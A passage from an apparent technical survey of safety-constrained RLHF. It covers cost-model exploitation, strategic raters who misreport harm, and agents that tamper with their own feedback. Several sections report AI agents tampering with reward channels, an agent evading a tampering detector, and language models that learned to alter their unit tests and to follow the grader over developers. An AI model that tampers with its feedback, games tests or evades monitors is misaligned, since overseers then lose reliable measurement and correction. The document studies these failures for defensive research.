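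| Training | Alpaca, safe by cost model | Alpaca, safe by GPT-4 | Llama, safe by cost model | Llama, safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | 81% | 60% | 54% | 25% |
| Rectified cost | 96% | 72% | 91% | 69% |

The rectified method did best according to both judges. But the gap between the judges, about 20 points before training, widened in all six cases, to 39 points for Safe RLHF on Alpaca. Exploitation of the cost model would produce this pattern. However, GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the models may just have been less safe on unfamiliar prompts.

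Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared cost models with human experts. They argued that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" rather than to meaning. They trained a replacement on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They had a Safe RLHF language model and their own model each answer 1,000 prompts, and scored all the answers with both cost models.

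| Language model | Cost model | Answers scored as safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| New | New | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model was better at avoiding false alarms. Among the Safe RLHF answers, it correctly passed 714 safe ones, while the old model passed only 86 and wrongly rejected at least 628. But when the two models scored an answer as safe, they were wrong about equally often.

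The new language model was trained against the new cost model, so exploitation should have raised the share of unsafe answers among those that passed. The share was 6.2%, compared with 9.2% for the Safe RLHF model, so this comparison shows no sign of exploitation at that strength of training. The paper also reports that the new model answered 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. This is weaker evidence, because the cost model used to train the new model also judged these answers.

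Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the false alarms. They argue that when raters compare several safe answers with each other, the many rankings can outweigh the few safety labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. In their example, this happens with five answers. But they count each label once, whereas the Safe RLHF loss includes both labels again in every comparison. With that correction, and the safer answer's cost fixed at −0.9 as in their example, the other answer's cost settles at −0.45, which is still safe. Their argument therefore doesn't explain the false alarms, although the false alarms do occur.

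### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

$$\text{average reward}-\lambda\max(0,\;\text{average cost}-d).$$

In the two-action problem, this penalty can produce the right mixture, which no fixed weight on the whole cost could do. With λ = 3, the learner plays A exactly 20% of the time, because playing it more often would add more penalty than reward. With the meter that reads half of A's cost, the same penalty leads the learner to play A 40% of the time, and the true cost is again twice the limit.

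Their theorem states that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. This assumes that rewards are never negative; otherwise λ must be twice as large. The theorem limits only the average learned cost, so it doesn't guarantee that any individual answer is safe or that true harm stays within the limit. The researchers chose λ by experiment rather than from the formula. At λ = 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

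A separate test changed the cost model and the penalty, individually and together. Human reviewers judged 64% of the original Safe RLHF answers safe. The new penalty alone raised this to 70%, the new cost model alone to 75%, and both together to 94%. These figures are better evidence of safety than the theorem, although they apply only to prompts like the ones tested.

### A confidence bound on the learned score

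A policy can also meet a limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts, trains the policy under a deliberately strict cost limit, then has it answer the remaining prompts. From the m costs on this held-out set, it calculates an upper bound on the average:

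$$\text{mean cost}+t\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt m},$$

where t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no policy.

Suppose a policy's mean harm score is −0.2, the standard deviation is 6 and the limit is zero. At one-sided 90% confidence, the t-value is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts, the upper confidence bound on the mean is −0.08 and the policy passes. With 1,000, the bound is 0.04 and the policy fails, although its measured mean is the same.

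Chittepu and colleagues proved that their method's chance of returning a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is no higher than a chosen error rate, here 10%. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. No policy returned in 30 trials exceeded the limit, a result that would occur about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%. GPT-4 rated the method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

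But both the theorem and the trials use the learned score as the cost. A larger test set makes the estimate of the average score more precise but does not correct errors in the score itself. If the cost model gives −10 to dangerous instructions disguised as a refusal, a policy that always writes such instructions is almost certain to pass.

The limit of zero also means less here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. Adding 5 to every cost doesn't change the differences between answers, so it doesn't change the training loss. The rankings therefore don't determine where zero lies, and a certified average cost below zero doesn't imply that raters would call the typical answer safe.

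The held-out test could limit the true share of harmful answers if people, rather than the cost model, judged them. For example, if they found no harmful answers in a random sample of 300, the true share would be below 0.8% with 90% confidence. This bound would hold however thoroughly the policy had exploited the cost model's errors, provided that the raters judged correctly and honestly and the policy could not influence their judgment.

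## Human raters who misreport harm for advantage

A test with human judges limits the true harm only if the judges report what they believe. People affected by the policy may have reasons to misreport. A resident who wants delivery drones gone may overstate their noise, and a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries may understate it.

Suppose five residents score the harm of a drone route at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the operator bars any route with a pooled score above 0.3. The mean is 0.24, so the route can open. If the last resident reports 1.0 instead of 0.4, the mean rises to 0.36 and the operator bars the route. Any report above 0.7 would have the same effect. The median is 0.2 in both cases.

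### What the median prevents and what it costs

A rule for combining reports is strategyproof if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older test of this property. The other participants' reports alone determine the menu of outcomes available to each participant, and an honest report must produce that participant's favourite outcome on the menu.

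In the example, the last resident can move the mean anywhere between 0.16 and 0.36. If that resident wants the pooled score to be close to 0.4, an honest report gives 0.24 but misreporting can raise it to 0.36, so the mean is not strategyproof. The median is 0.2 whatever the last resident reports, so lying gains nothing.

The median of five scores is above 0.3 only if at least three of them are, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. Suppose two residents live directly under the route and score its harm at 0.9, while the other three score it at 0.1. The mean is 0.42, but the median is 0.1, so the route opens.

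The operator could instead bar a route when any two scores exceed 0.3. This would let two badly affected residents protect themselves, but it would also let two liars block a harmless route. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no vote is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for one side never hurts that side. The operator can therefore require either two or three votes to bar a route without creating a reason to lie, and has to decide whether it is worse to allow a harmful route or to block a harmless one.

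Strategyproof rules give people a reason to reveal what they want, which may differ from how much harm they expect. An employee of a rival delivery company may think the route is harmless but still want it closed, and will then report a high score under any of these rules. The median only limits the damage. As with the pressure gauges, it stays within the range of the honest scores if fewer than half the raters lie.

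### Why preference training can be manipulated

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to steer a policy. Each labeler values an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. The training method estimates each labeler's weights from comparisons, then looks for the policy with the highest total value.

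In one of their examples, the first labeler cares only about one feature, say speed, and the second only about another, say quiet. Plan *a* scores 1/2 on both features, while plan *b* scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on quiet, so *a* has the higher total value, 1 against 3/4. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike quiet as much as they like speed, the reported total for *a* falls to 1/2 and the method picks *b*. The first labeler's true value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

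A method that protects the least satisfied labeler is also vulnerable, because labelers can gain by appearing less satisfied than they are. Suppose the second labeler values speed and quiet equally. Plan *a* then gives both labelers 1/2, while *b* gives the first 3/4 and the second 3/8, so the method should pick *a*. The same lie makes *a* appear worthless to the first labeler, and the method switches to *b*.

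One dishonest labeler can destroy nearly all the value. In another example, every labeler but one wants *a*, which has a total value of almost 1. The remaining labeler gains 0.01 from *b* and falsely claims to place a high value on a third feature of *b*, which nobody values. The method then picks *b*, and the true total value falls to 0.01.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for standard RLHF, which pools comparisons without tracking who made them. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, the trained model picks between two answers in proportion to their votes, which is strategyproof. The model they analyse doesn't search for the highest-scoring policy, as a learner does when it trains against a cost model built from such reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labelers can have an incentive to misreport when pooled training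 hides differences in their circumstances.

### The price of honest reports

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, or 20% with five labelers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a deterministic voting rule can select any of three or more options and is strategyproof, one fixed voter, the dictator, must always decide. Suppose each of five labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 4.95 in total, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, worth about 1 in total. Drawing the dictator at random doesn't help, because every favourite has about the same total value.

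The loss can be even larger when some people care much more than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that choosing a dictator at random can yield an arbitrarily small share of the best total value. This happens when a small group strongly opposes something that most people slightly prefer, as with the two residents under the drone route.

To protect such groups, they set a floor on each person's welfare and maximise the total above it. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Every method they tried without floors left some people worse off than a model that chose answers at random. Adding floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. But the floors rely on reported preferences, so people can gain by exaggerating. The strictest floor protects the least satisfied person as far as possible,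 which is the same rule that failed when someone lied about quiet.

### A median of learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's feature weights separately, with error bars. It takes the median weight for each feature across labelers, then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the error bars.

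The key assumption is that policies can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on whether each feature's median weight is positive or negative, so labelers in effect take a separate majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating doesn't help labelers who are outvoted, because it doesn't change which side has the majority, and the other labelers already have the result they want.

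With exact estimates, this is fully strategyproof. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most that labeler i can gain by lying is of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and κᵢ is larger when the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also settles for limiting the gain from misreporting, since strict strategyproofness is usually too restrictive.

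With k labelers who each provide n comparisons, the policy's own shortfall has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as labelers are added, and the second is of order k√(d/n). Doubling the number of labelers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing.

The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average, as it does when opinions are spread symmetrically, but harm is often lopsided. Suppose 80% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the other 20%, whom it harms, give it −0.9. The average is −0.1, so the policy should reduce the feature. The median is 0.1, so the algorithm increases it, however many people give feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave to future work rewards that are not weighted sums of known features, such as those from neural networks.

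### What carries over to a cost limit

People can manipulate an average of harm scores just as they can manipulate a total of reported values. But the 1/k bound doesn't apply to a single decision to bar or allow an action, because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof.

The median can fail to protect against misreported scores when several actions share one limit on harm. Suppose an operator can fly its drones on a north route or a south route, each with a reward of 1, or ground them for no reward and no harm. Average harm must be at most 0.2, and the operator measures each route's harm by the median of three residents' scores.

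| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second resident | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Third resident | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With honest reports, the best policy flies north half the time, because north earns more reward per unit of harm. The third resident's expected harm is then 0.45. If that resident reports 0.3 for south, the median for south falls to 0.3 and the policy flies south two-thirds of the time, which lowers the resident's expected harm to 0.33. But the average harm, measured by the honest median, is 0.33, well above the limit of 0.2.

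The resident gained by *understating* harm, and using the median didn't prevent it. The proof for the median algorithm requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently, but here the routes compete because they share a limit.

### A budget for false reports

A designer can also assume a maximum number of false reports without modelling why people lie. Ni and Lai (2026) make this assumption in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, where a learner runs K episodes. After each episode, a person says whether the result was better than a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest answer and can flip it, up to C times in total.

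The learner tries to maximise conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This suits rare harms, but it makes false labels matter more, because mislabelling a few bad outcomes can determine much of the score.

A false answer does the most damage when it concerns an unfamiliar kind of outcome, about which the learner has little other evidence. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and sets the weight before it receives the answer. This caps the influence of each flip, so the learner can widen its error bars enough to cover C of them. Its regret is of order

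$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features and κ is a lower bound on how sharply people's answers respond to differences in reward. When α = 0.2, the focus on bad outcomes multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the term for false answers by 5.

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and four kinds of attack. When the learner knew the transition probabilities, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 without the reduced weights. A version that ignored the attack sometimes had lower regret than either, but with 80 flips, its error bars, which a designer might use to certify safety, contained the true reward in none of the ten trials.

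Like the corruption budgets in online learning, this guarantee requires a valid upper bound on C. It suits a brief intrusion better than a lasting conflict of interest. If one rater in five always lies, C is K/5, and with α = 0.2 the second term is at least as large as K. The bound then doesn't guarantee that the average loss per episode will shrink, however long training lasts. The theorem also covers only lost reward, not violations of a separate cost limit.

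Looking for inconsistent raters is a poor way to estimate C, because a strategic rater can lie consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute much of the inconsistency to people who have no settled opinion.

### What ignoring incentives costs

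*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) measures the loss from treating strategic reports as honest. In its model, a planner visits recipients one at a time and divides a limited supply according to the needs they report. The planner wants to meet a similar share of each recipient's need and cannot charge for supplies.

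A simple strategyproof rule gives recipients what they request up to a fixed cap. Those who need less than the cap get what they need, and those who need more get the cap whether or not they exaggerate. In two-stage problems, this is the best strategyproof rule if receiving too much does recipients little enough harm. Otherwise, a rule that offers only certain amounts can do better, because people may not exaggerate if the next amount available is far more than they need.

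The researchers simulated three recipients in 1,440 scenarios. They took the planner's best rule for honest recipients and compared its results when recipients were honest and when they lied. The loss from lying averaged 36.4% when supply was 40% of expected demand and 34.0% when it was 60%. The loss was smaller when supply was very scarce, because even large requests brought little, and when it was plentiful, because recipients had no need to exaggerate.

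The best strategyproof rule recovered part of the loss. When excess supplies burdened recipients only slightly, its average gain over the naive rule was 12.0% if needs varied little and 7.9% if they varied a lot. These gains are averages over all supply levels, so dividing them by the peak losses would not give the share recovered.

Lies in harm reports probably also matter most for actions close to the limit. A version of the cap could let each street request up to four quiet hours a day. This removes the reason to exaggerate only if residents don't want more quiet hours than they need, since someone who would like no drones at all will always request four.

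### Payments, audits and peer comparison

Payments can discourage people from misreporting harm. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) describes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms as the classical solution. In the standard version, anyone whose report changes the decision pays the amount that everyone else loses from the change. Suppose a drone route is worth $60 to the other residents and does $40 of harm to one person. That person could block it by claiming more than $60 of harm, but would then pay $60 to avoid a $40 loss. If the harm were $80, an honest report would block the route and paying $60 would be worthwhile.

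This requires people to put a monetary value on harm and to be able to pay. It also makes victims pay for protection, which many public bodies would find unacceptable. Groups can still cheat by coordinating their reports.

Audits can replace payments if people expect to need the system again. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet consider a planner who gives a resource to whoever reports the greatest need for it in each round. An operator might, for example, keep drones away from one street each week. The planner sometimes checks the winner's true need afterwards and permanently excludes anyone who lied. Honesty pays when

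$$\text{audit probability}\times\text{expected future benefit}\;\ge\;\text{gain from lying now}.$$

To deter misreporting when audits have a 5% chance of happening, the future benefit a rater would lose if caught must be at least 20 times the gain from misreporting. The threat of losing that benefit is weak against someone who is about to move away or can return under another name.

With five participants, 10,000 rounds and a fixed 5% audit rate, the planner carries out about 500 audits. The total welfare loss is at most 400, where each round is worth at most 1. A second mechanism audits people more often when they have less to lose, especially near the end, and has an equilibrium with a total loss of at most 25. Its bound on the number of audits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but also with the cube of the number of participants. For five people and 10,000 rounds, the bound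 exceeds 1,100 before constant factors are included, so it guarantees fewer audits than the fixed rate only in much longer runs.

An audit of harm reports needs a trusted source of data, such as a noise meter that residents can't reach. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet extend their results to some audits that are noisy or that participants can distort.

Where no such measurement exists, a designer can compare raters with each other. Peer prediction rewards raters according to how well their reports predict or correlate with those of others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) cites the classical result that this gives raters an incentive to be honest if they all start with the same beliefs about what others are likely to see. The paper calls that assumption unrealistic and proves that a large, diverse pool of raters can make it unnecessary.

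The usual guarantee also assumes that raters care only about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) shows that this guarantee can fail when the reward isn't proportional to the score, as when only raters above a threshold receive a bonus. For yes-or-no reports, the paper presents a mechanism that makes honesty the best choice for any reward that rises with the score.

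In both cases, honesty is the best choice only if the other raters are honest too, and the payment must outweigh what a rater could gain by changing the policy. A $5 bonus won't deter someone who stands to gain $100 by misreporting. Peer comparison can also penalise the people whose reports matter most to a harm limit. If only two streets lie under the drone route, their residents' honest reports will differ from most others. Comparing each resident's report only with their neighbours' would fix this, but neighbours share an interest in the result and can easily agree on what to report.

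## Agents that can alter their own feedback

False readings can come from outside the learning system, as when a resident misreports drone noise. A policy can also cause them through its own actions, as when the learner in the two-action problem unplugged its meter.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem for rewards. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The two are equal in most states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

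"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem: if the designer rules out no reward function and no form of corruption, any policy's worst-case regret (the reward it loses relative to the best policy) is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Suppose a robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 for both. The true rewards could be 1 for cakes and 0 for the shower, or the reverse. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step. In at least one case, it therefore loses at least half the available reward.

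The argument also applies to a cost limit. Suppose one of two actions is harmful, with a true cost of 1, and the other is harmless, with a true cost of 0, but the measured cost is the same for both. A policy that takes the first action a fraction p of the time has an average true cost of p if that action is the harmful one and 1 − p if it is harmless. At least one of these values is 0.5 or more, so no single policy can guarantee that it meets a limit of 0.2, even though always taking the harmless action would meet it.

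### Why a cost limit makes a blind spot attractive

False rewards attract a learner directly, but false cost readings can attract it only if there is a limit on cost. In the earlier two-action problem, A has reward 1 and cost 1, and B has neither. Suppose there is also a second room, one step away, where the cost meter always reads zero. Without a cost limit, the learner has no reason to go there, since A earns 1 in either room and the walk wastes a step.

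With a limit, the multiplier λ soon becomes positive. If γ = 0.99, always playing A in the first room is worth 100(1 − λ), while walking to the second room and playing A there is worth 99, so walking is better once λ exceeds 0.01. In the original problem, λ had to reach 1 before the harmless action B became better than A. Leaving the metered room therefore becomes the better choice long before the penalty is strong enough to make the learner stop causing harm.

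The multiplier then hovers near 0.01, as it would if the limit hardly restricted the learner. The true discounted cost is about 99, but the limit is 20. Tightening the limit to zero would not help, because the measured cost in the second room is already zero.

### Feedback about one place from another

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes total ignorance, so Everitt and colleagues also considered designers who know that some states are safe from corruption and know a limit on how many of the others are corrupt. An agent might then treat its observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as the goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that this agent can still lose nearly everything. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss can be 0.99 per step, even if only two are. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best. If that state's observed reward is false,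 the agent can't discover the error from other states, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state.

Getting feedback about a state while in a different one removes this obstacle. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. In the paper's decoupled model, an agent in one state may receive a report about another, and corruption depends on where the agent receives the report. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, as it would with three pressure gauges if one were wrong.

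This proof holds whether the number is a reward or a cost. If the corridor had a camera that the robot could not affect, it would reveal the cost of playing A in the second room, and the robot would no longer have a reason to go there. But in the proof, the agent explores by moving at random through every state, including harmful ones, which a safety limit may not allow. Learning this way is also slow. With 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states, the bound on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps.

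Everitt and colleagues single out two sources of feedback that fit the conditions better than others. Written stories can describe any state, and people can give careful evaluations while the agent is back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable because the agent mostly learns about states close to its current one, where it may misperceive the person. None of these sources helps if the evaluator makes the same mistake in every state.

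When no other source exists, the agent can choose at random among the many states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. Similarly, if an agent picks at random from M states whose measured cost is within the limit, and at most q of those measurements are false, its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most q/M. With a thousand such states and one false measurement, the excess is at most 0.001, but the bound is useless with only two rooms.

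### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current state, taking its later consequences into account, so the learner can favour the action with the highest score without adding up future rewards.

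At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to score the other, the query k. The score comes back through a channel that a may have altered. The learner then changes the probability of k, not of a, in proportion to the score.

Write δ(s, k) for the honest score and c(s′) for the amount that tampering adds in the next state s′. With policy parameters θ and step size α, the update is

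$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big[\delta(s,k)+c(s')\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\,|\,s).$$

The next state depends on a but not on k, so the expected contribution of tampering is

$$\mathbb E[c(s')]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\,|\,s)\big]=0.$$

The second factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every action's score therefore cannot make every action more likely. On average, the update is the same as it would have been with unaltered scores.

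In an example from the paper, a desired action deserves a score of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time. If the learner queries the score of the action it takes, it sees 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so tampering scores higher. If it instead chooses which action to query independently of the action it takes, half of the scores for each action include the extra 10. The averages are then 6 for the desired action and 5 for tampering, which is the correct order. But the extra 10 adds noise, so it would take about 200 queries about each action for the difference of 1 to reach twice its standard error.

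Uesato and colleagues found that independent draws are not quite enough for Q-learning. When the policy happens to favour tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Over training, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though the two draws are independent at each step. A correction that gives rarer queries proportionally larger updates removes this effect. In 100 runs of the small example with different starting values, the corrected method favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none without decoupling.

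### When the offset does not cancel

The proof assumes that the supervisor's scores are accurate and that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings.

Some forms of tampering do little harm. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, the difference between two honest scores shrinks but keeps its sign, as long as the agent doesn't tamper all the time. Tampering is more dangerous when it raises only its own score. Suppose the honest scores are 1 for the desired action and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to the score on queries about tampering but nothing on other queries. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average score for tampering is 10p. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 0.1 and reinforces it when p is above 0.1, so the outcome depends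 on the starting policy.

The effects of tampering can also persist. A lasting shift that is the same for every query still cancels out, because the agent draws each new query independently of everything it did earlier. But a lasting change in how the supervisor judges particular actions doesn't cancel out. For example, if one act of tampering permanently persuades the supervisor that tampering deserves a 10, every later query about tampering returns 10, whatever action the agent takes at the time. Tampering can also leave the channel stuck on one number, in which case later queries carry no information and the policy stops improving.

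The paper deals only with approval, and a cost limit adds a difficulty it does not cover. The policy update depends on differences between scores, but the multiplier depends on the level of measured cost. Suppose action T does the same as A and also lowers the cost reading by 1, whichever action the query concerns. With independent queries, T has no advantage over A, so decoupling removes the incentive to tamper. But measured cost counts only the uses of A, so the multiplier stays steady when A makes up 20% of actions, however often the learner plays T. If the learner plays both equally often, the true cost is 0.4, twice the limit.

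The designer can correct this by using an action known to be harmless. If B's true cost is zero, the average reading for queries about B equals the shift, and the designer can subtract it from the readings before updating the multiplier. This works only if the shift is the same for all queries. Otherwise, the designer needs a trusted channel to update the multiplier.

### Tampering in a simulated building

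Uesato and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 3D building, where an agent collected apples for reward. The simulator stored feedback in the positions of movable blocks, so the agent could change its feedback by disturbing them. An episode counted as tampering if observed feedback ever differed from true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
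|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, sent past the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate.

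Training on approval, even without decoupling, produced much of the improvement. An agent trained on approval has no reason to prepare for tampering later, and these agents tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. In the two-room example, a learner that ignores future rewards would likewise gain nothing from the walk. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

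The conditions were favourable because the supervisor was a network already trained on the true reward. Each run took about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise one by one. People may also find it harder to judge actions the agent never takes, since they don't see the results.

The detector in the second row had caught every episode with tampering in recordings of another agent. But when its output was used as a penalty in training, the agent found ways around it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupled approval, so that training at least doesn't reward tampering the detector misses.

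### Detecting tampering without labelled examples

That detector learned from labelled examples of tampering, which a designer may not have. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for the case without such labels. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct, and a larger, more varied untrusted part. The untrusted part includes fake positives, where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector is given the text and the measurements but not the true outcomes.

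| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True question | Trusted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A short program that changes the contents of a vault | Three checks on the vault | Is the diamond still there? | Programs made only of simple actions |
| Stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | Three audits, as predicted by GPT-4 | Is the money really there, according to GPT-4? | Simple stories with less variety |
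| Text properties | A passage with conditional editing rules | Three properties of the edited passage | Does the passage meet the last condition? | Separate conditions, without rules that imitate the final edits |
| Function correctness | A programming task, its tests and a solution | The test results | Is the solution correct in general? | Solutions of at most four lines |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To predict whether a check will find the diamond, a model may have to infer where the diamond is. If so, its internal activity contains the diamond's location, and a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, might extract it. It is difficult to make the probe detect the true outcome rather than the prediction that all measurements will be positive.

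The simplest detectors learn from the trusted examples and rely on the result carrying over to the untrusted ones. Another approach learns what distinguishes examples with conflicting measurements, on the theory that failed tampering often fools some checks but not others. A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, and treats the examples least like the trusted successes as suspect. A fourth approach removes from the model's activations the direction that best separates all-positive measurements from the rest, then trains a probe on what is left. The last, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the model to make the overall prediction, so that the model is less likely to learn to treat successful tampering as success.

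Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUC for ranking real successes above fake ones. As a ceiling, they used the score of a detector trained with the true labels. On the diamond data, four detectors clearly beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the three newer probes did, while some baselines ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best detectors came to the ceiling on these two datasets. According to its discussion, they almost matched it, but according to its detailed results, none came close. On text properties, the search for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling.

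On function correctness, no detector reached the ceiling or beat the simplest baselines. The model predicted test results poorly, with an AUC of 0.77 for individual tests compared with 0.97 for the diamond checks. Conflicting test results also mean little here, because an honest mistake can fail one test and pass another. The fake positives are wrong solutions that pass every test, so they look more like the result of weak tests than of tampering.

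The researchers constructed all four datasets without training a policy to tamper, so they did not test the detectors against a policy that had learned to avoid them. This matters because training reinforces whatever a detector misses. Suppose 20 of 100 apparent successes are fake, as in the untrusted diamond data, and a detector rejects 90% of the fakes and 10% of the real successes. It passes 72 real successes and 2 fakes, so fewer than 3% of the accepted cases are fake. But a policy that is rewarded for accepted cases can learn to produce more fakes like those 2, just as a language model drifts towards answers that a fixed harm score underrates.

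Several of these methods also need more than the single cost value that a constrained learner usually receives, because they learn from conflicts between measurements. A designer who wants to detect tampering this way would have to record several measurements of the same harm.

### Models that follow the grader

Models can learn to tamper with their feedback during ordinary training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two language models that learned to alter their own unit tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They asked how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. They did not test whether a detector could catch individual cases of tampering.

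A model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave alike as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users or developers who preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the preferences. If the copies' behavior then differed in the direction of the grader's described preferences, the model was following the grader.

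After gpt-oss-120b learned to alter tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists rose from 33 percentage points to 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues also tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later stages favored the grader over users or developers more than earlier stages did. The balance between users and developers changed much less.

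In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
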